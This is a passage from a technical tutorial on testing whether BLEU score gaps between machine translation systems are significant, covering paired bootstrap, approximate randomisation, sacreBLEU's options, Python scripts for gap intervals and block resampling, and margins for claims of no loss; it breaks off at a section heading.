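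Drawing with replacement means a sentence can appear several times in one resample and not at all in another. In a set of 300, a typical resample contains about 190 different sentences and leaves out the other 110. The method assumes, as Koehn states openly, that drawing *n* sentences from the *n* available ones is as good as drawing *n* new sentences from an unlimited supply.

The four-sentence toy test set illustrates steps 2 to 4. The two systems differ only in the Committee sentence, where the original has "meet" and the variant has "gather". The table gives their scores on the original test set and on three possible resamples.

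| Sentences drawn | "meet" system | "gather" system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, House, Dog, Prices (original set) | 54.4 | 35.4 | 19.0 |
| Committee, House, House, Prices | 58.6 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Committee, Committee, House, Prices | 72.7 | 42.0 | 30.7 |
| House, House, Dog, Prices | 34.4 | 34.4 | 0.0 |

The whole gap comes from one sentence, and that sentence is missing from about 32% of resamples. The lower end of the interval is therefore exactly zero, even though the measured gap is 19 points.

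The same thing can happen on a real test set. Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of the Tohoku-AIP-NTT output with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra tokens lowered the precisions for the whole output, but a paired bootstrap test found no significant difference. With a large test set, the altered sentence is missing from about 37% of the resamples, and in those the two outputs score the same.

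#### Why the systems translate only once

Reusing the stored counts is valid only if each sentence's translation doesn't depend on the rest of the test set. Zhang and Vogel point out that this holds for most systems, which translate each segment independently. With 300 sentences, two systems and ten numbers per sentence, 10,000 resamples take about 60 million additions, which a laptop finishes in seconds.

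A system that reads a whole document before translating breaks this assumption, because its translation of a sentence can depend on the surrounding sentences. For such a system, step 2 draws whole documents instead of single sentences. Drawing documents is also safer when the test set has several sentences from each document, because sentences from the same document tend to be similar in difficulty.

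#### How many resamples

Two bootstrap runs on the same data give slightly different intervals because each run draws its samples at random. Zhang and Vogel measured this variation on their 18.4-point system, whose interval was about ±0.8 points, by computing the interval 5,000 times at each of several settings.

| Resamples per interval | Typical variation in the ends of the interval, in BLEU points |
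|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

They concluded that intervals are reliable from about 2,000 resamples, and in a separate comparison they found little change beyond 20,000. The extra computing takes so little time that 10,000 is a sensible default. More resamples reduce only the randomness of the calculation, not the uncertainty that comes from having 300 sentences.

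### A constructed example with 300 sentences

The numbers in this example are invented. Two fine-tuned versions of one model translate a test set of 300 sentences. Model A scores 30.0 and model B scores 31.2, so the gap is 1.2 points in favor of B. The researcher runs 10,000 resamples, and the resampled gaps are roughly normally distributed around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap:

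$$1.2 \pm 1.96 \times 0.7 = -0.17 \text{ to } 2.57$$

Zero lies inside the interval. By the rule that Zhang and Vogel give, the researcher cannot declare a significant difference.

The standard error of 0.7 is plausible for related models. It corresponds to a *k* of about 12 in the planning formula, compared with about 17 for clearly different systems. The standard error would be much larger if the researcher calculated it from a separate interval for each model and treated the two as independent. For the first of his 300-sentence sets, Koehn found a single-system interval of 26.5 to 30.7, or about 2.1 points either side. If A and B had intervals that wide, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.5 points, and matching the precision of the paired calculation would take almost five times as many sentences.

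#### Why two versions of the test disagree

The researcher could also apply Koehn's original rule, which counts one system as better if it wins at least 95% of the resamples. Model A wins a resample when the gap is below zero. Zero is 1.71 standard errors below the gap of 1.2, and about 4.3% of a normal distribution lies at least that far below the mean. Model B therefore wins about 95.7% of the resamples, so it is better by this rule with 95% significance.

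Both calculations use the same resamples and a 5% level, but they allocate the 5% differently. The 95% interval corresponds to a two-sided test. It cuts off 2.5% of the resampled gaps at each end, so it excludes zero only if the losing system wins fewer than 2.5% of the resamples. Koehn's rule is a one-sided test that allows up to 5% at the losing system's end. The two disagree when the losing system wins between 2.5% and 5% of resamples. With a standard error of 0.7, this happens for measured gaps between 1.15 and 1.37 points.

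A 90% interval, which cuts off 5% at each end, matches Koehn's rule. Here it runs from 0.05 to 2.35 and just excludes zero.

A one-sided test makes sense when the researcher decides before scoring that only an improvement in one direction matters, for example because they would discard a new version that scored the same as the old one or worse. Koehn's rule instead chooses the direction after scoring, based on which system wins. If the two systems are equal, each has about a 5% chance of winning often enough to be declared better, so the total chance of declaring a difference is about 10%. Using the two-sided interval or requiring a system to win 97.5% of resamples reduces that chance to about 5%.

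The number of resamples matters more when the result is close to the threshold. With 1,000 resamples, the share of resamples that A wins would vary between runs by about 0.6 percentage points around 4.3%, so about one run in seven would put it above 5% and reverse the conclusion under Koehn's rule. With 10,000 resamples, this would almost never happen.

### Approximate randomisation

The bootstrap estimates how far the measured gap might be from the true gap. Approximate randomisation starts from the opposite end. It assumes that the systems do not truly differ and measures how often chance alone would then produce a gap as large as the one observed. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, give the algorithm for translation metrics, and it uses the same stored counts:

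1. Compute the gap between the systems on the test set and drop its sign.
2. For each sentence, toss a fair coin. On heads, exchange the two systems' counts for that sentence, and on tails leave them alone.
3. Add up the counts on each side, compute the two BLEU scores, and record the gap between them without its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *R* times, and let *c* be the number of trials in which the gap is at least as large as the original one.
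5. The p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

If the systems are interchangeable, as assumed, either could have produced either translation of a given sentence, so every exchange in step 2 gives an equally likely result. For 300 sentences, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of exchanges, too many to list, so the program tries a random selection. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the original arrangement as one of the possibilities and keeps the p-value from being zero.

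The toy systems differ only in the Committee sentence, where one has "meet" and the other "gather". Swapping their outputs for the House, Dog or Prices sentences changes nothing, and swapping the Committee sentence turns the gap of 19 points into −19. Every possible arrangement therefore has an absolute gap of 19 points, so the p-value is 1. One differing sentence cannot show that a system is generally better, however much it changes the score.

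In the 300-sentence example, the gaps after random exchanges would center on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A gap of 1.2 points or more in either direction would occur in about 9% of trials, so the p-value is about 0.09. The test is two-sided because step 3 drops the sign. Like the two-sided interval, it shows no significant difference.

Approximate randomisation gives a p-value but, unlike the bootstrap, no confidence interval, because its resampled gaps centre on zero and not on the measured gap. It also makes a weaker assumption than the bootstrap, since, as Riezler and Maxwell explain, it does not require the test sentences to represent the population they came from. Strictly speaking, its conclusion concerns only the two sets of outputs tested. Researchers have disagreed about which test is more accurate.

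### Running the tests with sacreBLEU

Both tests are options of sacreBLEU. With references in one file and each model's output in another, the commands are:

```
sacrebleu refs.txt -i modelA.txt -m bleu --confidence -f text
sacrebleu refs.txt -i modelA.txt modelB.txt -m bleu --paired-bs
sacrebleu refs.txt -i modelA.txt modelB.txt -m bleu --paired-ar
```

The program treats the first output file as the baseline and compares every other file with it. Scoring both outputs in a single command also guarantees that they share the same settings and references.

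| Option | What it computes | Default repetitions | Option to change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| --confidence | A 95% bootstrap interval for each system's score | 1,000 | --confidence-n |
| --paired-bs | A p-value for each gap by paired bootstrap, and an interval for each system | 1,000 | --paired-bs-n |
| --paired-ar | A p-value for each gap by approximate randomisation | 10,000 | --paired-ar-n |

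The random number generator starts from a fixed seed, 12345, so the same command on the same files always gives the same numbers. This hides the variation between runs. A researcher with a borderline result can set the environment variable SACREBLEU_SEED to a different integer and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the test needs more resamples, and picking the seed with the better result would defeat the purpose of the test.

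The first command prints a line such as "22.675 (μ = 22.669 ± 0.598)". The first number is the score on the actual test set, μ is the average score over the resamples, and the last number is half the width of the interval. The documentation warns that an interval for one system may reveal little and recommends paired tests.

#### Reading the output

The documentation shows both paired tests on English-German systems from the 2017 WMT competition, with a system called LIUM-NMT as the baseline. The program prints the two tests in separate tables, and their BLEU results together are:

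| System | BLEU and 95% interval | p-value, paired bootstrap | p-value, approximate randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIUM-NMT (baseline) | 26.6 ± 0.6 | | |
| online-A | 20.8 ± 0.6 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| online-B | 26.7 ± 0.7 | 0.3077 | 0.8066 |
| online-F | 15.5 ± 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| online-G | 18.2 ± 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The intervals are for the individual scores, and the program does not print one for the gap. It marks p-values below 0.05 with an asterisk.

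Three systems score far below the baseline, and no resample or trial produced a gap large enough to raise their p-values above the minimum each test can return, which is 1 in 1,001 for the bootstrap and 1 in 10,001 for approximate randomisation. The randomisation p-values are ten times smaller only because that test ran ten times as many trials.

Neither test finds a significant difference for online-B, which is unsurprising for a gap of about 0.1 points. The program rounds scores to one decimal place, so the actual gap could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The option "-w 4" prints four decimals.

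The two p-values for online-B, 0.31 and 0.81, are surprisingly far apart for tests of the same gap. The explanation lies in how the program turns resampled gaps into a p-value. Its bootstrap matches the one in Moses' *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, a script from an older translation toolkit. A comment in the script records that its author changed the algorithm in 2008 to follow Riezler and Maxwell, so it no longer applies Koehn's rule of counting wins. The calculation has three steps:

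1. Drop the sign of every resampled gap.
2. Subtract the average of these unsigned gaps from each of them.
3. Count how often the result is at least as large as the measured gap, and divide by the number of resamples.

The subtraction in step 2 should center the resampled gaps on zero, as they would be if the systems did not differ, but by then the gaps have already lost their signs. When the measured gap is large compared with its standard error, nearly all resampled gaps have the same sign, and step 3 can count only those at the upper end. The result is close to a one-sided p-value, about half the two-sided one. When the measured gap is close to zero, the unsigned gaps still average about 0.8 standard errors, so the subtraction removes too much. A measured gap of exactly zero would get a p-value of about 0.42 instead of 1.

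These effects explain the online-B result. A two-sided p-value of 0.81 means the gap is about a quarter of a standard error. For a gap of that size, the three-step calculation gives a p-value of about 0.30, close to the 0.3077 that the program printed.

In the constructed 300-sentence example, the choice of calculation decides the verdict:

| Calculation | Result | Difference at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
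| Two-sided 95% interval | −0.17 to 2.57 | No |
| Approximate randomisation | p ≈ 0.09 | No |
| Koehn's rule | B wins 95.7% of resamples | Yes |
| Paired bootstrap in sacreBLEU | p ≈ 0.04 | Yes |

Other tools have the same ambiguity. Evaluatio, a Python library that resamples the per-sentence counts from sacreBLEU, has a paired bootstrap test. Its documentation describes the p-value as the share of resamples in which the worse system beats the better one. That is a one-sided p-value, which would be about 0.04 in the example, but the documentation labels it two-sided. Doubling it gives about 0.09, close to the approximate randomisation result. The documentation also recommends 5,000 to 10,000 resamples for stable p-values, more than sacreBLEU's default of 1,000.

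#### Which version to use

The examples in the sacreBLEU documentation come from version 2.0.0, released in August 2021. The newest version listed on piwheels is 2.6.0, from 12 January 2026. Anyone comparing a new model with an old one should rescore both outputs with the same version instead of reusing a score from an earlier run, and should report the signature with the result.

### Computing the interval for the gap

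*Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) argues that researchers should compare language processing systems by bootstrap intervals for the difference instead of significance tests or claims to the best score. It comes with a Python module for such intervals. For BLEU, a short script is enough, because sacreBLEU can supply the counts for each sentence:

```python
import numpy as np
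from sacrebleu.metrics import BLEU

scorer = BLEU(effective_order=True)

def read(path):
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        return [line.rstrip("\n") for line in f]

def counts(outputs, references):
    rows = []
    for out, ref in zip(outputs, references):
        s = scorer.sentence_score(out, [ref])
        rows.append([s.sys_len, s.ref_len, *s.counts, *s.totals])
    return np.array(rows, dtype=float)

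def bleu(rows):
    t = rows.sum(axis=0)
    precisions = t[2:6] / t[6:10]
    penalty = min(1.0, np.exp(1 - t[1] / t[0]))
    return 100 * penalty * precisions.prod() ** 0.25

refs = read("refs.txt")
a = counts(read("modelA.txt"), refs)
b = counts(read("modelB.txt"), refs)
n = len(refs)

rng = np.random.default_rng(12345)
gaps = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    drawn = rng.integers(0, n, n)
    gaps.append(bleu(b[drawn]) - bleu(a[drawn]))

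print("Scores:", bleu(a), bleu(b))
print("Gap:", bleu(b) - bleu(a))
print("Standard error:", np.std(gaps))
print("95% interval:", np.percentile(gaps, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The line that computes *drawn* picks one set of sentence numbers, and the next line uses that set for both models. This makes the method paired. Drawing separate sentences for A and B would lose the benefit of pairing.

The two scores the script prints should equal those from the command line. A mismatch usually means the tokenisers differ. For a language such as Japanese, the user has to name the tokeniser when creating the scorer, for example with tokenize="ja-mecab". The "effective_order" setting prevents a warning about single sentences and does not affect the counts. The script uses one reference per sentence. It applies no smoothing, which makes no difference for a few hundred ordinary sentences but would matter for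 a test set so small that some resamples contain no 4-gram matches.

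## How far the tests can be trusted

Resampling methods achieve their nominal rates (95% coverage for a confidence interval, 5% Type I errors for a test) only when their assumptions hold. Researchers have checked these methods against very large test sets and human judgments.

### Koehn's check of the 95% level

For each of 100 broad samples of 300 sentences, Koehn computed a 95% bootstrap interval for the Spanish system's BLEU score and checked whether it contained 28.9, the score on the full test set. The interval did so for 97 samples. That result is consistent with a true coverage rate of about 91% to 99%, so the method is not badly wrong, but 100 intervals are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 97%.

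He then checked the paired bootstrap on score differences between systems. His nine pairs of systems and four test set sizes gave 4,140 comparisons. For each one he noted the share of resamples that the leading system won, and he counted the conclusion as correct if the same system also led on the full set of 30,000 sentences.

| Share of resamples won | Correct | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,042 |
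| 99–99.9% | 100% | 738 |
| 98–98.9% | 99% | 245 |
| 95–97.9% | 98% | 394 |
| 90–94.9% | 95% | 363 |
| 80–89.9% | 88% | 520 |
| 70–79.9% | 77% | 324 |
| 60–69.9% | 72% | 253 |
| 50–59.9% | 52% | 261 |

Koehn concluded that the method is fairly accurate and errs on the side of caution. His sampling may explain some of the caution. The bootstrap assumes random draws, but broad samples are spread evenly over the corpus, so their scores vary slightly less.

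Riezler and Maxwell complained in 2005 that researchers were reporting gaps of 0.3 BLEU points at confidence levels as low as 70%. In Koehn's experiment, almost a quarter of the conclusions at the 70% level were wrong.

At 95% or above, about 10 of the 2,419 conclusions were wrong, and nine of those came from test sets of 100 sentences. This made Koehn doubt sets of that size, but the errors are about as frequent as the theory predicts. With 100 sentences, a true gap of 0.5 points and a standard error of 1.7, the worse system should win at least 95% of the resamples in about 2.6% of test sets, and Koehn observed 2%. With 300 sentences, the prediction is 1.6% and he observed 1%. The bootstrap therefore seems to have worked normally at 100 sentences. Such small sets have low power, so they produce few correct conclusions relative to the wrong ones.

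Koehn's table does not measure the Type I error rate, because every pair of systems in it had a true gap of at least 0.5 points. If two systems are equal, any significant difference between them is a wrong result, whatever the confidence level. The share of correct conclusions also depends on which systems a researcher compares. Someone who tests many fine-tuned versions with tiny true gaps should expect fewer than 98% of the significant results to be right.

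### The dispute between the two tests

Measuring Type I errors requires systems that do not truly differ, so Riezler and Maxwell tried to build some. They started from a statistical translation system that produced 1,000 candidate translations per sentence, and trained a second model to choose among them. They then made five variants of the second model by exchanging features that carried the same information. The variants gave slightly different output but should have been equally good.

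They compared each variant with the original on 2,000 short sentences using NIST, a metric related to BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams. The last column of this table is new and shows their bootstrap p-values doubled.

| Variant | Gap in NIST score | Approximate randomisation | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
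| 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

The bootstrap p-values are lower in every row. Riezler and Maxwell used a strict threshold of 0.015 because they were making five comparisons. At that level the bootstrap declared three differences and approximate randomisation declared none. They concluded that the bootstrap is more prone to Type I errors and recommended approximate randomisation. (Their paper describes a Type I error as a failure to reject a true null hypothesis, and so does the documentation of sacreBLEU. That would be the correct decision. The error is to reject it.)

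Nine years later, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) pointed out in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* that the two columns are not comparable. The published bootstrap is in effect one-sided, because it drops the signs of the resampled score differences before subtracting their average, while approximate randomisation, as published, is two-sided.

Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the two sets of p-values comparable, and the difference between them disappears. In two of the five rows, the doubled value is slightly higher than the other. Graham and colleagues left open whether the flaw was in the experiment or only in the printed algorithm, but such a regular factor of two suggests that the experiment had it too. Their corrected version subtracts the average from the signed differences before taking absolute values.

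Another weakness of the experiment is that systems built to be equal may still differ in quality. Even approximate randomisation gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons, which is surprising if the systems were equal. All five comparisons share the same original system, so one small real difference, or one lucky set of sentences, could have produced all five results. *Statistical significance testing* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a paired bootstrap gave p = 0.03 for two models that differed only in their random seed. That result may be a false alarm, or the models may really differ.

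#### A comparison with human judges

Graham and colleagues ran a larger experiment with systems of differing quality. They used all 12 Spanish-to-English and all 11 English-to-Spanish systems from the WMT 2012 competition. Online workers made about 144,500 judgments of how much of the meaning each translation preserved and how fluent it was. Removing unreliable workers left between 1,000 and 1,550 judgments per system on each scale. The researchers tested every pair of systems for a significant difference in meaning scores, with fluency as a tie-breaker, and treated the results as the correct answers.

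They then ran three tests on the BLEU scores: Koehn's paired bootstrap, a one-sided bootstrap with the subtraction done correctly, and one-sided approximate randomisation.

| Language pair | Pairs of systems | Conclusions that match the human result, all three tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 66 | 53 (80.3%) | 68.7–89.1% |
| English to Spanish | 55 | 34 (61.8%) | 47.7–74.6% |

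With BLEU, the three tests agreed on every pair of systems at each of the 5%, 1% and 0.1% levels. With three other metrics, the number of correct conclusions never differed by more than two between tests. For one pair of Spanish-English systems with close BLEU scores, 13, 14 and 11 trials counted against the leading system in the three tests.

This is good evidence that the choice of test hardly matters for test sets of WMT size, which have thousands of sentences, as long as the tests are all one-sided or all two-sided. It does not show whether the same holds for 100 or 200 sentences. Changing the test did not remove any of the wrong conclusions, so they must come from BLEU or from noise in the human ratings. Graham and colleagues described the English-Spanish result as no better than a coin toss, because the interval includes 50%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 55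 pairs come from only 11 systems and are not independent.

### What the dispute means for sacreBLEU

The calculation that Graham and colleagues criticised is still in use, in the Moses script and in the sacreBLEU bootstrap that matches it.

With the corrected order of operations, the bootstrap p-value for online-B would be about 0.8 instead of 0.31, in line with approximate randomisation. The mismatch is harmless for a gap of 0.1 points, because the difference is not significant under either test. The p-values are closer to the significance threshold in the documentation's comparison of online-B with the baseline on chrF, a metric that counts matching character sequences. They are 0.0240 with the bootstrap and 0.0385 with approximate randomisation.

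The mismatch matters for borderline gaps. If the resampled gaps are roughly normal, the Moses calculation gives a p-value below 0.05 whenever the measured gap exceeds about 1.60 standard errors, while a two-sided test requires 1.96. Two equally good systems differ by more than 1.60 standard errors in about 11% of comparisons, so the Type I error rate is more than twice the 5% that the threshold implies.

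A user can correct the bootstrap test's inflated error rate by declaring a difference only when the p-value is below 0.025, which brings the rate back to about 5%. Approximate randomisation does not need this correction.

### Sentences from the same document

Both tests treat the sentences as independent, but a model that handles a document's topic badly tends to lose on several sentences from that document at once. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives an algorithm that computes the randomisation test exactly for certain metrics, without random trials, but it also assumes independent items.

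Drawing single sentences from such a test set breaks up the documents and makes the interval too narrow. Koehn's consecutive blocks show how large this error can be for a single system. The scores of his 100 blocks covered 16 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.2, but his bootstrap intervals for 300 sentences extended only about 2.1 points either side of the score. A nominal 95% interval of that width around a block's score would contain the true score only about half the time.

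The effect on the gap between two systems' scores is smaller. The next table shows how often a two-sided 5% test would declare a difference between equal systems if every document had ten sentences. The rates come from the survey formula for clustered samples. The correlation is between sentences of the same document, in how much each sentence favors one system over the other.

| Correlation within documents | Actual Type I error rate |
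|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 24% |

#### The block bootstrap

The usual remedy is to resample whole documents, a form of the block bootstrap. The program draws as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, and adds up the counts from all their sentences. This keeps each document's sentences together, so the resampled score differences vary as much as they would with new documents. The documents can differ in length because BLEU uses pooled counts.

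The script for the gap needs only a different way of drawing. Here *docs.txt* holds one document name for each line of the test set:

```python
docs = np.array(read("docs.txt"))
groups = [np.flatnonzero(docs == d) for d in np.unique(docs)]

gaps = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    picked = rng.integers(0, len(groups), len(groups))
    drawn = np.concatenate([groups[i] for i in picked])
    gaps.append(bleu(b[drawn]) - bleu(a[drawn]))
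```

For many WMT test sets, sacreBLEU can print the document names with the option "--echo docid". If a test set is one long text, such as a transcript, the researcher can cut it into blocks of 10 or 20 consecutive sentences and resample the blocks instead of documents. Trying several block lengths helps check whether the blocks are long enough. If the interval keeps getting wider as the blocks get longer, sentences are related over a longer distance than the shorter blocks cover.

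For approximate randomisation, the equivalent step is to toss one coin per document and exchange all of its sentences together.

### Very small sets

The bootstrap uses the sample in place of the population, as Graham (2016) explains in *MT Significance Testing*. A small sample is a poor substitute, partly because it tends to understate how much the population varies. The table shows how often a 95% percentile interval would contain the true value if the score were a simple average of normally distributed values. BLEU is not such an average, so the figures are a rough guide.

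| Independent units in the test set | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | almost 95% |

The block bootstrap treats each document as one unit, so a set of 300 sentences from five long documents belongs in the first row. No resampling method can make up for having so few documents.

Closely related models raise a similar problem even when the test set is large. If two fine-tuned versions translate 270 of 300 sentences identically, the whole difference in BLEU comes from the other 30. In an extreme case, the models might differ on only a few of the 300 sentences, with model B better on every one.

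| Sentences that differ | Resamples that contain none of them | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? | p-value, approximate randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13% | No | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.9% | No | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.8% | Yes | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.6% | Yes | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.2% | Yes | 0.031 |

When the two models' outputs differ on only four or five sentences, the tests disagree, and approximate randomisation is right. Suppose they differ on four. If the models are equally good, each of those sentences is as likely to favor A as B, so all four will favor the same model one time in eight. A 95% interval that excludes zero on this evidence is too narrow.

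Riezler and Maxwell quote a warning from Eric Noreen's textbook on computer-intensive tests that the bootstrap can reject the null hypothesis because its resampled distribution has the wrong shape, even when the systems do not differ. Graham and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem, since separate WMT systems rarely produce the same sentence. A researcher comparing versions of one model should count the sentences on which the outputs differ, and rely on approximate randomisation if only a few dozen do.

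On very small test sets, a resample can also contain no 4-gram matches. If only three sentences in the set contain a match, about 5% of the resamples will include none of the three. The Moses script gives such a resample a BLEU score of zero, and a program with smoothing gives it a small positive score, so the lower end of the interval depends on whether and how the program smooths.

### One extreme sentence

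Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence with a repeated token in Chinese-English as well as Japanese-English. For Chinese-English, BLEU fell from 36.6 to 32.2, again without a significant difference. Replacing the sentence with an empty line left both systems' scores unchanged to one decimal place. They concluded that the size of a gap does not determine whether it is significant.

The Japanese-English scores show why the bootstrap behaves this way. Adding 10,000 useless tokens lowered BLEU from 25.5 to 18.7, so if the brevity penalty played no part, the original output had about 27,500 tokens. The score gap in a resample then depends only on how many times the altered sentence was drawn.

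| Times drawn | Share of resamples | Gap in BLEU points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 18% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 6% | 13.3 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 15.1 or more |

The 95% interval runs from 0 to 13.3 points. The Moses calculation counts only the resamples in the last two rows, where the gap is at least 12.4 points, so the p-value is about 0.08.

The result is reasonable, because one failure does not show that a system is worse in general. But the failure could matter to users. Marie and colleagues say the altered sentence simulates defects in translation software, for example on extremely long inputs. A significance test on BLEU is the wrong way to find such defects.

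An extreme sentence can also hide a real gap. Here the standard error of the gap is about 4.7 points, so a true difference of 2 points on all the other sentences would go unnoticed. The length ratio that sacreBLEU prints would reveal the problem, since the altered output is more than a third longer than the original. A more general check is to leave out each sentence in turn and see how far the gap moves:

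```python
gap = bleu(b) - bleu(a)
shift = np.array([gap - (bleu(np.delete(b, i, 0)) - bleu(np.delete(a, i, 0)))
                  for i in range(n)])
print(np.argsort(-np.abs(shift))[:10] + 1)
```

The last line prints the line numbers of the ten sentences that most influence the BLEU difference. If one of them accounts for much of the difference, the researcher should read it. If the cause is a software fault, the researcher should fix it and rerun both models. Deleting the sentence because it hurts the preferred model would bias the comparison.

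### The bias of resampled scores

BLEU is a non-linear function of its counts, so the average of the resampled scores differs slightly from the score on the actual test set. In the sacreBLEU example, the score is 22.675 and the resampled average is 22.669. This difference is smaller than the random error of an average over 1,000 resamples, about 0.01.

As the test set shrinks, the bias grows roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, while the standard error grows only in proportion to 1/√*n*. The biases of two systems largely cancel in the difference between their scores. A bias of a quarter of a standard error would lower the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94%, so the bias makes little difference for ordinary outputs and a few hundred sentences.

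The difference between the mean of the resampled BLEU gaps and the measured gap becomes large when a few sentences dominate. In the Japanese-English experiment, the resampled gaps average about 5.6 points, and the measured gap is 6.8. Comparing the two takes one more line of code, and a clear mismatch is a reason to look for an extreme sentence before trusting the interval.

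## Reading the result, and when an interval is needed

The constructed example with 300 sentences gave a gap of 1.2 BLEU points and a 95% interval from −0.17 to 2.57. A decision such as whether to replace model A with model B depends on where this interval lies relative to zero and to the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

### What an interval can show

Suppose the researcher decided beforehand that a gap of less than half a BLEU point would not justify the change. The table gives example intervals for the gap (B minus A) and what each one means.

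| 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 3.2 | B scores higher, by enough to matter |
| 0.2 to 2.0 | B scores higher, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | B scores higher, by too little to matter |
| −0.3 to 0.4 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −0.17 to 2.57 | Undecided, since B may be slightly worse or much better |

The first three results would be significant at the 5% level and the last two would not. Of those two, the interval from −0.3 to 0.4 is good evidence that the models score about the same, while the one from −0.17 to 2.57 leaves the question open. A non-significant result therefore does not by itself show that two models are equal, and on a few hundred sentences it is usually inconclusive.

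Values near the middle of an interval fit the data best, and the fit worsens gradually towards the ends and beyond. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists as a common misreading the belief that the data rule out every value outside the interval. In the constructed example, a true gap of zero fits the data about as well as a true gap of 2.4 points.

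#### A case with 371 sentences

Dhar, Thokchom and Singh (2026), in *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair*, used the Moses toolkit to build translation systems for Pnar, a language with about 0.4 million speakers in northeast India. They measured the effect of a reordering model, which learns how word order changes between the languages, and a tuning step, which adjusts the system's weights to raise BLEU on a small development set. They computed paired bootstrap intervals on 371 test sentences.

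| Direction | Change | Gap | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pnar to English | Reordering | +3.72 | 3.16 to 4.30 | < 0.001 |
| Pnar to English | Tuning | −2.50 | −3.24 to −1.75 | < 0.001 |
| English to Pnar | Reordering | −1.02 | −2.19 to 0.11 | 0.084 |
| English to Pnar | Tuning | −3.22 | −3.96 to −2.43 | < 0.001 |

Three of the four results are clear. Even the lower end of the first interval, 3.16 points, is more than a quarter of the 11.24 points that the system scored without reordering. The intervals imply standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6 points, smaller than the 0.89 points that the planning formula's general value gives for 371 sentences. This is probably because the scores are low and the versions share components.

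The English-to-Pnar reordering result is inconclusive. Dhar and colleagues correctly write that they cannot reject the possibility of no true difference at this test set size. But most of the interval lies below zero, and its lower end is a loss of about a fifth of the score, so the data are some evidence of a real loss.

They also treat the lack of significance as support for their explanation of the gap. They think the version without reordering scores higher only because it copies English words into its output, and copied names match the reference. The interval has no bearing on this explanation, because resampling cannot show whether a BLEU gap reflects better translation. A system that gains matches by copying names would do the same on new sentences, so the BLEU gap would be real, and a larger test set would confirm it.

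This result also depends on which version of the test the researcher runs. The gap is about 1.74 standard errors. The paired bootstrap option in sacreBLEU, which is in effect one-sided for a gap of this size, would give a p-value of about 0.04 and mark the gap as significant.

### Supporting a claim of no loss

Researchers often want to show that a cheaper, smaller or faster model translates as well as the original. A non-significant difference cannot support this claim, because a small enough test set makes almost any difference non-significant. The claim needs a margin, which is the largest loss the researcher would accept:

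1. Before scoring the models, write down the margin and the reason for it.
2. Compute the paired interval for the gap (new model minus old).
3. If the whole interval lies above minus the margin, conclude that the new model loses less than the margin.
4. Otherwise, report that the test set is too small to support the claim, or that the loss is too large.

Claiming that two models are equivalent, and not only that the new one is no worse, also requires the upper end of the interval to lie below the margin.

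Unlike an ordinary test, which starts by assuming no difference, this procedure assumes an unacceptable loss until the data rule it out. With a 95% interval, a model whose true loss equals the margin passes about 2.5% of the time. Statisticians often use a 90% interval instead, which raises this rate to 5%.

Researchers must set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always choose one that fits. The Pnar reordering model would pass with a margin of 2.2 points, but few people would have chosen that margin in advance for a system that scores 11.

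BLEU has no agreed margin. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* that a BLEU gap of 0.27 points is no better than chance at predicting which system human judges prefer, so a margin much smaller than that would be hard to justify. The margin should also depend on the benefit of the change. A one-point loss may be acceptable if the new model needs half the memory, but any loss may be too much if the change saves nothing.

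Showing that a loss is small takes many test sentences. If the two models are truly equal, the 95% interval has an 80% chance of excluding a loss as large as the margin when the margin is 2.80 standard errors. This requires (2.80*k*/margin)² sentences, with *k* as in the planning formula.

| Models | *k* | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different systems | 17.1 | 9,200 | 2,300 | 570 |
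| Related models | 12 | 4,500 | 1,100 | 280 |
| Models with the same output for about 80% of sentences | 8.2 | 2,100 | 530 | 130 |

With 300 test sentences, a researcher comparing two related models can expect to rule out a loss of about 2 BLEU points, but not a loss of 1 point.

#### A claim of no loss on 1,500 segments

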